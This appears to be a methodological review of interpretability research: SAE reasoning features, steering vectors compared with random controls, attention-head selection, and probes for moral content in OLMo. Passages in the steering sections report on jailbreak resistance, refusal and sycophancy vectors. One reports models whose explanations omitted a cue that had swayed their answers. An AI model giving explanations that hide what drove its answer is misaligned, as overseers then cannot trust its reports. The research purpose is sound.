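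To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contained typical reasoning phrases, and remain stable when the wording changed. Gemini made the final judgement. None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations or the 126 in the others met these criteria.

These criteria are strict, and the search targets worst cases. Ten rounds allow fifty attempts of each kind, so a feature can fail even if only 6% of the attempts produce counterexamples. The result shows that counterexamples exist for every feature, but not how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary text. The paper also reports no test on a known positive, such as a feature for Chinese text, so we can't rule out that almost any feature would fail this procedure.

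Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One false positive describes how to find out whether a car's tyres need air, including which label to check and which tyre looks low. Many people would call this simple plan reasoning. One false negative reduces a passage about how to approach a question to a single statement about how context helps AI systems, which removes most of the reasoning along with the wording. Other examples are convincing, including a sculpture description that activated a feature for technical vocabulary.

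Lin and colleagues add a control to the paraphrase test. They score each feature by taking the share of its activation that survives a paraphrase and subtracting the share that survives when the original words are shuffled. A feature that keeps 60% of its activation after paraphrasing and 20% after shuffling scores 0.4. A negative score means that the feature depends more on the words than on their arrangement into a meaningful text. The median score rose steadily from token-driven to context-dependent features, so the two tests give broadly similar rankings of how abstract the features are.

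### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why SAEs might retain a recurring word and lose the reasoning around it. They describe the model's activity on a reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g,

where v is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and a is its strength. The vector g stands for the content, which varies from text to text. It is spread randomly over m other directions and has an expected squared length of 1.

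The SAE in this example has all the right directions, so without a penalty it would reconstruct h perfectly. With a penalty of λ times the total activity, the best solution moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2. Any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, each coordinate loses 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The content is as strong overall as the cue, but its coordinates are typically only 1/√m in size.

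| Content directions (m) | Typical coordinate | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | less than 0.001% |

In general, the theorem states that the expected squared length of the content that survives is at most

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√m/(2b).

The bound falls exponentially as m grows, while the loss to the cue stays the same.

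A second version covers SAEs that keep only the K largest coordinates. It limits the surviving share of the content to (K/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2), which is about 9% for K = 5 and m = 1,000. For realistic values, this bound is too loose to be informative. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had about 160 active features per token, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. Even if the content filled nearly all of those dimensions, the bound would be above 100%, while the actual share would be about 35%.

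The more important assumption is that every text uses all the content directions a little. If each text instead used just one of 100 directions at full strength, the penalty would reduce that coordinate from 1 to 0.8, as it does for the cue. Real reasoning may be closer to this case, since a given step might subtract two numbers or rule out a possibility, but rarely combines many such operations. An SAE could represent these steps with 100 separate features, but each would be active on only about 1% of the texts, so a ranking by d would discard it. The bias towards cues would then come from how researchers select features, not from the sparsity penalty.

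### Responding to "wait" and taking part in reasoning

A feature can respond to "wait" and still have a role in reasoning. When a model writes "wait", the word becomes part of its input, and a feature active there might help the model reconsider the previous step as it generates later tokens. The same feature would respond when a researcher inserts "wait" into a news report. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

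Ma and colleagues amplified three features rather than ablating any to see whether they take part in reasoning. They describe the result as minimal changes or degradations, but amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. There was no comparison with random features, so the drop is not evidence for or against a role in reasoning.

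Other studies report that features associated with reasoning change what a model writes. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* selects such features by their activity on vocabulary typical of reasoning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses this work alongside the injection tests, which it says can cast doubt on labeling features as abstract reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because a feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could lengthen its reasoning even if the feature does not represent doubt.

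Better performance after steering doesn't show that a feature represents reasoning either. Lin and colleagues amplified one feature chosen for its activity on reasoning words, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 90.4%. Amplifying a random fifth of all features at a lower strength raised it to 90.1%. The interventions differ in size, but the gain doesn't require a feature selected for reasoning.

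Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in a contrast concerned with harm. Assogba and colleagues had compared plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's refusals. When Lin and colleagues repeated the selection, 21 of the 25 selected features were active almost only on the first token of the plain requests. The request comes later in a jailbreak, so position differed along with context. Steering with these 21 features raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%. With the other four, which responded to content, the share was 50%, and with a random direction of the same strength as the 21 features, it was 63%. The selected features helped as a defence mostly because they included ones that mark the start of a text, not because they responded to harm.

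### Evidence that survives stricter controls

Changing an SAE's input can produce features that depend less on individual words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, where a text revises an earlier choice. After selecting the features, they had a language model rewrite each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the words typical of it, and the other kept those words but removed the reasoning.

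When backtracking was expressed without the usual words, the best passage-level feature detected 66% of cases, while the best features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This is substantial evidence that a single feature can respond to backtracking in new wording. But the removed and retained words included trigger words of the two token-level SAEs, not those of the passage-level SAEs. The passage-level features may have their own trigger words, which this test would miss.

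The results across all five kinds of reasoning are also less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of reasoning texts without trigger words that were detected and the share of reasoning-free texts that were correctly ignored, so a detector that never responds scores 50%. Three versions of an SAE that combines two training goals scored 59% to 64%, compared with 47% and 26% for the token-level SAEs.

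Reasoning may be easier to find in directions that combine many features or coordinates than in single features. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed a backtracking direction from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, so the word "wait" had not yet appeared. The direction did not directly make "wait" or "but" more likely as the next token, but adding it to the same DeepSeek model increased backtracking far more than adding random noise or a direction for deductive steps.

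This rules out the simplest lexical explanation, but the main outcome was how often words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared. Ward and colleagues checked this measure against human and automated judgements of backtracking. The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking, since it was often present without it and sometimes absent when it occurred. Ward and colleagues suggest the direction is one of several signals the model combines.

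Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, also intervened on several features at once. They took a small set of SAE features from a run in which a model wrote out its reasoning and copied them into a run in which it didn't, which increased the probability of the answer. This suggests that the set carries something useful, but not necessarily that any one feature in it represents reasoning.

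Researchers can also avoid lexical confounds by defining the behaviour without reference to words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through internal steps rather than written text. It counts a case as backtracking when one answer leads for at least three steps, then another leads for at least three and becomes the model's final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of these events, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Researchers looking for backtracking features could use these events as labels, so that a feature could not match the labels just by detecting a word like "wait".

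### Running the test on a fairness feature

Suppose a contrast between texts about fairness and neutral texts selects a feature whose top tokens are "fair" and "unfair". The feature may respond to the words, to the fair or unfair treatment the text describes, or to both. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction for beauty, where one feature might respond to the word and another to a description of a beautiful scene.

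The test needs texts in which the word and the treatment vary separately. The activations below are invented.

| Text | Word present | Unfair treatment | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was unfair that only Nina got a bonus for their work | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| Omar and Nina did the same work, but only Nina got a bonus | No | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| Omar and Nina can both spell "unfair" | Yes | No | 8 | 4 |
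| Omar and Nina did the same work, and both got a bonus | No | No | 1 | 1 |

On average, the word adds 7 to feature A's activation and unfair treatment adds 1. For feature B, the word adds 3 and the treatment adds 5. Ma and colleagues' injection test could classify both features as token-driven, because the word alone raises both activations. But B also responds clearly to unfair treatment described in different words, so calling it just a word detector would be misleading.

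A full test would need many such sets, covering situations as varied as unequal pay, a biased referee and somebody jumping a queue. The researcher should use separate texts to find the feature's trigger words, then remove all of them, including those with no obvious connection to fairness, from the versions meant to contain no trigger words. A sentence such as "The county fair opens on Saturday" would show whether the feature responds to the spelling "fair" regardless of its meaning.

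The insertion test also needs control words. If adding "unfair" to neutral text raises the activation by d = 0.9 and adding "dreadful" raises it by 0.8, most of the effect probably comes from the unpleasant tone. Adding words that are common in the fairness texts but not among the feature's top tokens would show how much any insertion changes the activation.

The researcher should fix the test texts in advance and report how often the feature is right, since a determined search would probably find counterexamples to any feature. The researcher should also run the same test on a known positive and, as a baseline, on features selected by contrasting past and present tense. If the known positive passes and the fairness feature responds only to the words "fair" and "unfair", the researcher can reject that feature's label, but would still have to test combinations of features before concluding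 that the model doesn't represent fairness.

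## Steering vectors and attention heads against random controls

A feature that responds to unfair treatment might not influence what the model writes. To test for influence, researchers often compute a steering vector from a contrast, add it to the model's activity and check whether the output changes as intended. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes the output somehow, so the test needs random directions for comparison. The result can depend on how researchers draw these directions and how many they draw.

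### From a contrast to a steering vector

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, a different group from the one that studied hallucination neurons, use NormBank, a collection of everyday situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. On a boat, for example, cooking is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Each prompt describes a situation, lists the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:". For N pairs of situations, they record the activations h of one layer at that last token and average the differences:

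v = (1/N) Σ [h(expected) − h(taboo)].

On new prompts, they add this vector at the same layer and position,

h ← h + αv,

with a strength α of 0.8, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "A" towards "C".

The prompt stays the same and only the activations change, so the added vector must have caused any change in the output. A probe's accuracy could not show this causal effect. But at the end of these prompts the model is about to answer with a letter, so the vector may make "C" more likely in addition to anything it represents about social expectations.

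### How demanding a random vector is

The usual control for a steering vector v is a norm-matched random vector, which has the same length as v and is added at the same layer and position. In the simplest version, the random vector is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely.

For a small push, the change in the model's preference between two answers is about

α × |g| × |v| × cos(g, v),

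where g is the gradient, the direction that changes the preference fastest. Gao and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with the changes they observed, and the two correlated at 0.83 at a strength of 0.8. An isotropic vector in d dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 0.016 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. A vector with a cosine of just 0.1 would therefore have about six times the typical random effect. Gao and colleagues' vectors had an average cosine of 0.33 with the gradient for the letters, so it is unsurprising that they beat random vectors easily.

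The average effect of random vectors is a poor baseline. A vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and have roughly opposite effects, so the average will be close to zero even if single random vectors change the output a lot. A researcher needs to know how widely the individual effects vary.

### Reassigning the answer letters

Gao and colleagues kept each vector fixed and changed only how the model had to give its answer. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected), with five random vectors for each.

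| Answer format | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| A taboo, B normal, C expected (the original) | 4.94 |
| A expected, B normal, C taboo (reversed) | 0.00 |
| The words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" | 5.49 |
| Invented words that the prompt defines | 4.71 |

The standardised effect is the average difference between the steering vector's effect and a random vector's effect on the same questions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions. An effect of 4.94 therefore means that the steering vector's effect exceeded the random vectors' by a similar amount on nearly every question, not that it was 4.94 standard deviations above that of a typical random vector. Across the five random vectors, the standardised effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06.

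With the letters reversed, the vector still moved the preference by 3.19 in log-likelihood towards the letter that had originally stood for the target, compared with 4.63 in the original format. Its average effect on the meaning was 0.02, close to the zero one would expect from a vector that only follows letters.

| Vector | Effect on letters | Movement towards the intended meaning, reversed format |
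|---|---|---|
| Taboo to expected | C +2, A −2 | A − C = −4 |
| Taboo to normal | B +2, A −2 | B − C = +2 |
| Normal to expected | C +2, B −2 | A − B = +2 |

The three movements are each far from zero, but they cancel out and add up to zero. With four models, 8 of the 12 effects would be positive, and Gao and colleagues report 6 to 8, depending on the random vector.

Three other results suggest that the vector acts mainly on the letters. A vector taken from the end of the situation's description, before the options appear, had almost none of the effect on letters (0.004 instead of 0.218 on a probability scale). A vector built from the gradients for the letters had about twice the effect of the original. The part of the original vector that lay along directions affecting the letters made up 15.4% of its squared length but, on its own, produced 96.3% of the effect.

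The vector's large effect on the words "taboo" and "expected" suggests that it carries something besides letters, but this could be a push towards the words themselves. A control vector computed from the labels without any situation had an effect of 2.62 on the words, close to the 2.85 reported for the original vector. The original vector also did not help the models tell the two situations in a pair apart. Compared with random vectors, it lowered how often they ranked the pair correctly by 1.48 percentage points in the original format and changed it by less than one point in the others.

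In a broader test that also varied the order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters. In a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments of the letters. The vectors for that dataset mostly came from middle layers, which may explain the difference from NormBank, where the preference for letters was absent halfway through the models and appeared only later. Averaging vectors from all six assignments of letters to labels reduced the effect in the original format from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised the effect on the words from 2.85 to 3.91.

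Multiple-choice results may also not predict what a model writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but did not make them refuse more in open-ended answers. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, made open-ended answers more sycophantic but did not raise the multiple-choice score.

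### Three kinds of random direction

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an isotropic vector ignores this. A covariance-matched vector is instead a weighted sum of real activations h₁, …, hₙ, with their average subtracted and a random weight εᵢ for each:

r = (1/√(n − 1)) Σ εᵢhᵢ.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another. On average, half of an isotropic vector's squared length lies along each coordinate, while about 99% of the variance of r lies along the first. The more demanding control is therefore r if the output depends on the first coordinate, and the isotropic vector if it depends on the second.

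A third option is to shuffle the labels and repeat the fitting procedure that produced the steering vector.

| Random direction | What the target rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any push of this length would work |
| Covariance-matched | Any push along directions of normal variation would work |
| Refitted on shuffled labels | Any direction the procedure extracts from these prompts would work |

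Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared the last two. The study gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models then explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether their explanations still depended on which option the expert had named.

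For each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh fitted a unit vector v that distinguished their cues. One intervention removed the activations' component along v, h ← h − (h·v)v, at the point where the model had given its answer. Eftekharizadeh measured the effect as the change in the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation, as a share of the change caused by naming another option in the prompt.

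In Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in the differences between cues, but removing them had an effect of only 0.28%. This was still significantly more than the effect of removing covariance-matched directions in all three repetitions, so with that control alone, the result would have looked specific to the cue. But directions refitted on shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, and the study had required this share to be reliably below 50%.

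The shuffled control may be too strict, because the refitted direction could retain some of what the model uses to encode the named option. Shuffling changes which options each difference is assigned to, but the direction is still a combination of real differences between prompts with different cues. Eftekharizadeh also notes that shuffling changes which options are compared with which, and calls the control a stress test rather than a clean isolation of the cue.

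Edits along vectors of equal length can also differ greatly in size. If the activations are (10, 1), removing the first component changes them by 10, and removing the second changes them by 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, edits along the shuffled directions were about as large as edits along the cue directions (0.83 to 1.04 times), so size does not explain their similar effects.

The size of the edits does matter for the one result that met the study's criterion. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue had an effect of 0.05%, reliably more than either control. But edits along the shuffled directions were only about 37% as large, so a shuffled direction that was equally effective per unit of change would have produced about 37% of the effect, below the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass but doesn't treat it as clean evidence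 that the explanation uses the cue.

### Why three random draws are too few

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) steered Qwen3.5 4B with three vectors at once. For 50 versions of the trolley problem, the vectors represented a utilitarian view, procedural justice, and the sacrifice of a few for the many. For 50 versions of a task about a company's public-relations crisis, they represented empathy, accountability, and minimalism. For each vector, Deng identified the 50 tokens whose scores it raised most when used alone, then counted the prompts on which those tokens became more probable when all three vectors were active.

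Deng ran the same procedure with three sets of random vectors. The table shows the number of prompts, out of 50, on which the probability rose.

| Direction | Real vector | Random set 1 | Random set 2 | Random set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 44 | 35 | 38 | 5 |
| Localised sacrifice | 44 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Procedural justice | 40 | 9 | 26 | 30 |
| Empathy | 29 | 24 | 21 | 32 |
| Accountability | 39 | 25 | 24 | 27 |
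| Minimalism | 35 | 22 | 22 | 38 |

The random vectors moved the output the "right" way on 10% to 76% of prompts, with an average of 48%. A researcher who had drawn only the third set would have concluded that the utilitarian vector was far better than chance (44 against 5) and that the minimalism vector was worse than chance (35 against 38). With only the second set, the utilitarian vector would have had a smaller lead (44 against 38).

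Deng tests each count against a coin toss, which gives a p-value of 0.000000016 for 44 out of 50. But the random vector that scored 5 is even further from the 25 expected from coin tosses. By a two-sided binomial test, six of the 18 random results differ significantly from 25 (Deng counts four), whereas coin tosses would produce about one. The prompts are versions of the same task, so a vector that lowers the probability on one of them will probably lower it on many others. Using more prompts would measure the effect of each vector more precisely but would not show how much random vectors differ from one another.

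The standard deviation across the 18 random results is about 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for coin tosses. If random results followed a normal distribution with this spread, about 5% would exceed 77%. Four of the six real vectors exceeded that threshold, but those for empathy (58%) and minimalism (70%) did not. The threshold is a rough estimate because it pools different directions and rests on three random sets. Ranking a real vector against three random ones cannot give a p-value below 1/4, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random vectors.

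Across all cases, the real vectors moved the output in the right direction 77% of the time, compared with 44%, 50% and 51% for the three random sets. Gao and colleagues' vectors also beat random ones for every model and contrast in three of their four answer formats. Contrastive vectors therefore often have effects that random vectors lack, but these comparisons don't show which part of the contrast produces the effect.

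### The vector depends on the comparison set

A steering vector for honesty is the average activation on honest texts minus the average on some other texts. Replacing comparison set C with set D changes the vector by exactly the average for C minus the average for D. If the honest texts are stories about people, subtracting weather reports instead of lies would leave in the vector whatever distinguishes those stories from weather reports, and that difference might affect the output more than honesty does.

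Deng's vectors suggest how large this shared part can be. Each is the difference between the activations for a statement of some view and those for a neutral task prompt. The three vectors for the public-relations task all use the same neutral prompt, and their pairwise cosine similarities are 0.74 to 0.87. If the activations for all four prompts differed in unrelated and equally large ways, sharing the neutral prompt would by itself give a similarity of 0.5. The rest could come from other things the three statements have in common, such as being statements rather than tasks. A random vector lacks this shared part, so the empathy vector could outperform it without containing anything specific to empathy. The minimalism vector would be a stricter control for the empathy vector.

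Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, varied the source texts. They computed vectors by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers to the same questions. One vector came from 80 pairs where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and another came from pairs where it gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Both vectors were supposed to point towards correctness, but they pointed in nearly opposite directions. This held for two models and three datasets, including one on social bias and one on safety.

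The comparison may exaggerate the reversal, because it uses a two-dimensional projection fitted to the two sets of differences, and the vectors could be more similar in the remaining dimensions. But a steering experiment with Gemma 3 4B also suggests a reversal. A fixed vector meant to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that such vectors reflect the probability the model assigns to an answer, which is often higher for correct answers. A vector meant to favour safe or unbiased answers could also work by favouring probable ones, and a comparison with random vectors would not reveal this.

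### Attention heads and matched random sets

When researchers select attention heads, the control is a random set of heads, which raises similar questions about matching. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. They selected the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total, in 12 ways, one for each combination of image source (comics or photographs), question type (about a panel's position, or asking for an object by description) and place where they measured attention (the question, the model's answer or the last token of the prompt).

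They tested each set of heads in two ways. Masking stopped the heads from attending to the image. The masking score was the drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop with an unrelated image. Steering forced the heads to attend to just one of four pictures. The steering score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the correct picture, minus the probability when they attended to a wrong one.

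Each discovered set was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer, then with 20 more in which each replacement head also attended to images about as much as the head it replaced. The table shows the discovered set's rank among the 21 sets in each comparison, where 1 is the best.

| Images, question, attention from | Steering, layer | Steering, layer and attention | Masking, layer | Masking, layer and attention |
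|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, position, last token | 9 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| Comics, position, answer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comics, position, question | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comics, description, last token | 21 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| Comics, description, answer | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Comics, description, question | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Photographs, position, last token | 8 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Photographs, position, answer | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
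| Photographs, position, question | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photographs, description, last token | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Photographs, description, answer | 9 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Photographs, description, question | 9 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For masking, the choice of control hardly matters. Heads found from attention in the question or the answer rank first in almost every case, and heads found from the last token never do. For steering, no set of discovered heads ranks first against random heads from the same layers, but four sets do when the random heads are also matched on attention, so matching on more properties doesn't always make a control harder to beat.

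Ranking first among 21 gives a p-value of 0.048, which is not significant after correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 layer-matched random sets for the two selections based on descriptions and attention from the question. Masking these selections had effects of 0.116 and 0.126, while the random sets averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. Both effects were thus 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random mean, and each had a corrected p-value of 0.048. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since masking 400 random heads had an effect of only 0.025.

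Steering scores varied much more between random sets. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the discovered sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used just one random set, so the same discovered heads could have looked either excellent or useless depending on which set was drawn. The range may be wide partly because the intervention is strong and removes all of the heads' attention to the rest of the image. In a pilot with weaker steering, several discovered sets appeared to separate from the random ones.

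## Probes for moral content

A series of three 2026 papers runs several of these baselines on moral content in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The papers' probes detect moral sentences almost perfectly, but similar probes detect tense and grammatical number just as well. Comparing the directions the probes learn gives better evidence of something specific to morality, although emotion could still explain part of it.

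### The pairs and the probes

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the first paper of the series, uses pairs based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on a few basic concerns, here care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one. Some pairs differ by one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others differ by several. In one of these, the manager in the moral sentence promotes the most qualified candidate despite personal ties, and the manager in the neutral sentence promotes whoever applied first. Because the moral sentence may describe a good act or a bad one, the probes learn to detect moral relevance rather than right and wrong.

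In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each moral foundation at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe's input is the average activation over a sentence's tokens, a list of 2,048 numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote 1,200 sentence pairs from hand-written examples, and the experiments use 40 for each foundation, 32 for training and 8 for testing. For every foundation, at least one probe reached 100% accuracy, and no probe scored below 87.5%.

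### Why 64 sentences are enough

The 32 training pairs contain 64 sentences, while the probe has 2,049 parameters, one for each coordinate plus an offset. Unless the activations line up in some unusual way, a linear probe with this many dimensions can separate the 64 sentences perfectly however they are labelled, even if the labels are shuffled.

High accuracy on new sentences is not guaranteed, but it doesn't take much. Suppose the D coordinates vary independently, and their true effect sizes have a spread of s around zero. A simple classifier takes the difference between the two average activations of n training sentences each as its direction. Its accuracy on new sentences is then about

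Φ(√D × s² / (2√(s² + 2/n))).

With D = 2,048 and n = 32, a spread of 0.1 gives a score of 80%. A spread of 0.2, the value assumed earlier for a change of tense, gives 99.8%. Small differences add up across the coordinates. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers these scores, but a modest difference between the two sets is still enough for a high score.

The test sets are also small. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, and each reported peak is the best score from 16 layers. In the untrained model, the best layer scored between 62.5% and 75%, depending on the foundation. Chance could produce these scores, since if the predictions at every layer were independent random guesses, the best layer would get at least 12 of 16 sentences right almost half the time.

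A word-only classifier is a much stronger baseline here than the untrained network. Across all 240 pairs, a classifier given only which words each sentence contained reached 86%. Probes on the untrained network averaged 59% across layers, rising to about 96% after 36,000 training steps. A researcher who compared the trained probes only with the untrained network would credit training with 37 points, but the trained probes beat the word-only classifier by only about 10.

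### Sentences that share a verb

To reduce the role of single words, Reblitz-Richardson wrote a second set of 200 pairs in which both sentences describe the same action. These pairs contrast right with wrong rather than moral with neutral. The set has four constructions of 50 pairs each and excludes 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder". The examples below are shortened.

| What differs | Shared part | Moral / immoral | Accuracy from words alone |
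|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to … her brother | protect / humiliate | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf to the … stranger | hungry / wealthy | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister … | safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the … prisoner | innocent / guilty | 0.57 |

A classifier given only the words scored 0.63 over all 200 pairs, which sets the lexical floor. Both members of each pair were kept together in either the training or the test set. Within each construction, probes on the trained model scored 0.20 to 0.28 above the floor. Subtracting the floor serves the same purpose as selectivity, but the floor is computed with the real labels and without the model's activations. In a stricter test, the probe was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting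 words. It averaged 0.848, compared with 0.598 for the words alone.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral valence from context. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a classifier that counts words treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while a trained model probably gives them similar vectors. A probe trained to score "protect" above "humiliate" could therefore also score "safe" above "hurt", regardless of the lie or the secret. A classifier trained on the model's input vectors would be a fairer baseline. The probes worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that the layers add something to those vectors but doesn't show how much.

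A different design would remove this shortcut. Take four invented sentences:

| | the nurse | the kidnapper |
|---|---|---|
| She helped | right | wrong |
| She stopped | wrong | right |

Each word appears once in a right act and once in a wrong one, so word counts and the pleasantness of single words cannot predict the label. The label is an exclusive-or, and some models encode exclusive-ors even of unrelated features, so the researcher should also test the probe on new verbs and new people.

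The lexical floors also predict when probes start to work during training. The order in which average accuracies first reached 70% matched the order of the floors exactly.

| Probe | Accuracy from words alone | First step at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Right or wrong, same verb | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 0.59 | 6,000 |

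Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the order in which the model appears to learn morality and grammar could reflect how easily words separate each dataset. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the model learns morality first.

### Six moral and six non-moral concepts

Nearly every probe is close to 100% accurate, so accuracy can't show whether the foundations have anything in common. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compares the probes' directions by calculating the cosine similarity between their weights for all 15 pairs of foundations. At layer 7, all 15 similarities were positive, with an average of 0.26.

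This average is far above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions, but any six contrasts between eventful and bland sentences might produce directions that have something in common. To test this, the paper adds an arbitrary-contrast baseline:

1. It takes six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (such as formal or informal wording), grammaticality, tense, number and topic.
2. Each concept gets 32 training pairs, and each sentence has its own matched counterpart, as in the moral set.
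3. The same kind of probe learns each contrast at the same 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B.
4. The 15 cosines between the non-moral directions are averaged in the same way.
5. The 32 pairs are resampled 200 times to estimate the uncertainty of each average and of the difference between them.

A further version replaces the matched counterparts with one set of 40 neutral statements that all six non-moral concepts share.

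| Concepts and comparison sentences | Mean cosine (95% interval) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral, matched counterparts | 0.013 (0.005 to 0.020) | 100% |
| Moral, matched counterparts | 0.24 (0.22 to 0.25) | 94% to 100% |
| Non-moral, one shared neutral set | 0.53 (0.51 to 0.55) | 100% |

The moral figure is slightly below 0.26 because resampling makes the directions noisier. The first two rows differ by 0.223, with an interval of 0.202 to 0.244, so the probing procedure alone doesn't create the common component. The accuracies in the last column also show that failed probes don't explain the low cosines in the first row. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the moral foundations from tense.

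The third row shows how much the cosine depends on the comparison sentences. A shared reference point can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5, as with the steering vectors that all used one neutral prompt. This weakens one of the paper's replications, which uses 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists validated with human respondents. In OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine for these scenarios was 0.42 to 0.62, but all six directions shared a neutral baseline. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high values to the small sample, but the shared baseline could also account for them. With the original matched pairs, the 7B model gave 0.19 to 0.24, which is better evidence that the result holds in a larger model. The non-moral battery was run only on the 1B model.

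The comparison also favours the moral concepts because they belong to a single category. Care and loyalty are both kinds of moral concern, while tense and topic share no such category. A stricter test would use six members of one non-moral category, such as six sports, each with its own matched neutral sentences. If the sports also had an average cosine of 0.26, the foundations would have no more in common than the members of an ordinary category.

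In the same paper's study of moral dilemmas, the size of the result depends heavily on the baseline. Each dilemma sets two moral foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for those two foundations accounted for 11.8% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, about 120 times the 0.1% that two random directions would account for. But directions for two foundations not involved in the dilemma accounted for 4.4%, so the relevant foundations accounted for only about 2.7 times as much as unrelated ones.

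### Emotion and other kinds of value

Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main unresolved objection. Sentiment is only one of the six concepts in the non-moral battery, so the battery doesn't test whether emotion is what the moral directions share. The missing control is a set of emotional but non-moral contrasts, such as finding a wasp versus a spoon in one's soup. A quicker check would be to compute the cosine between the existing sentiment direction and each moral one.

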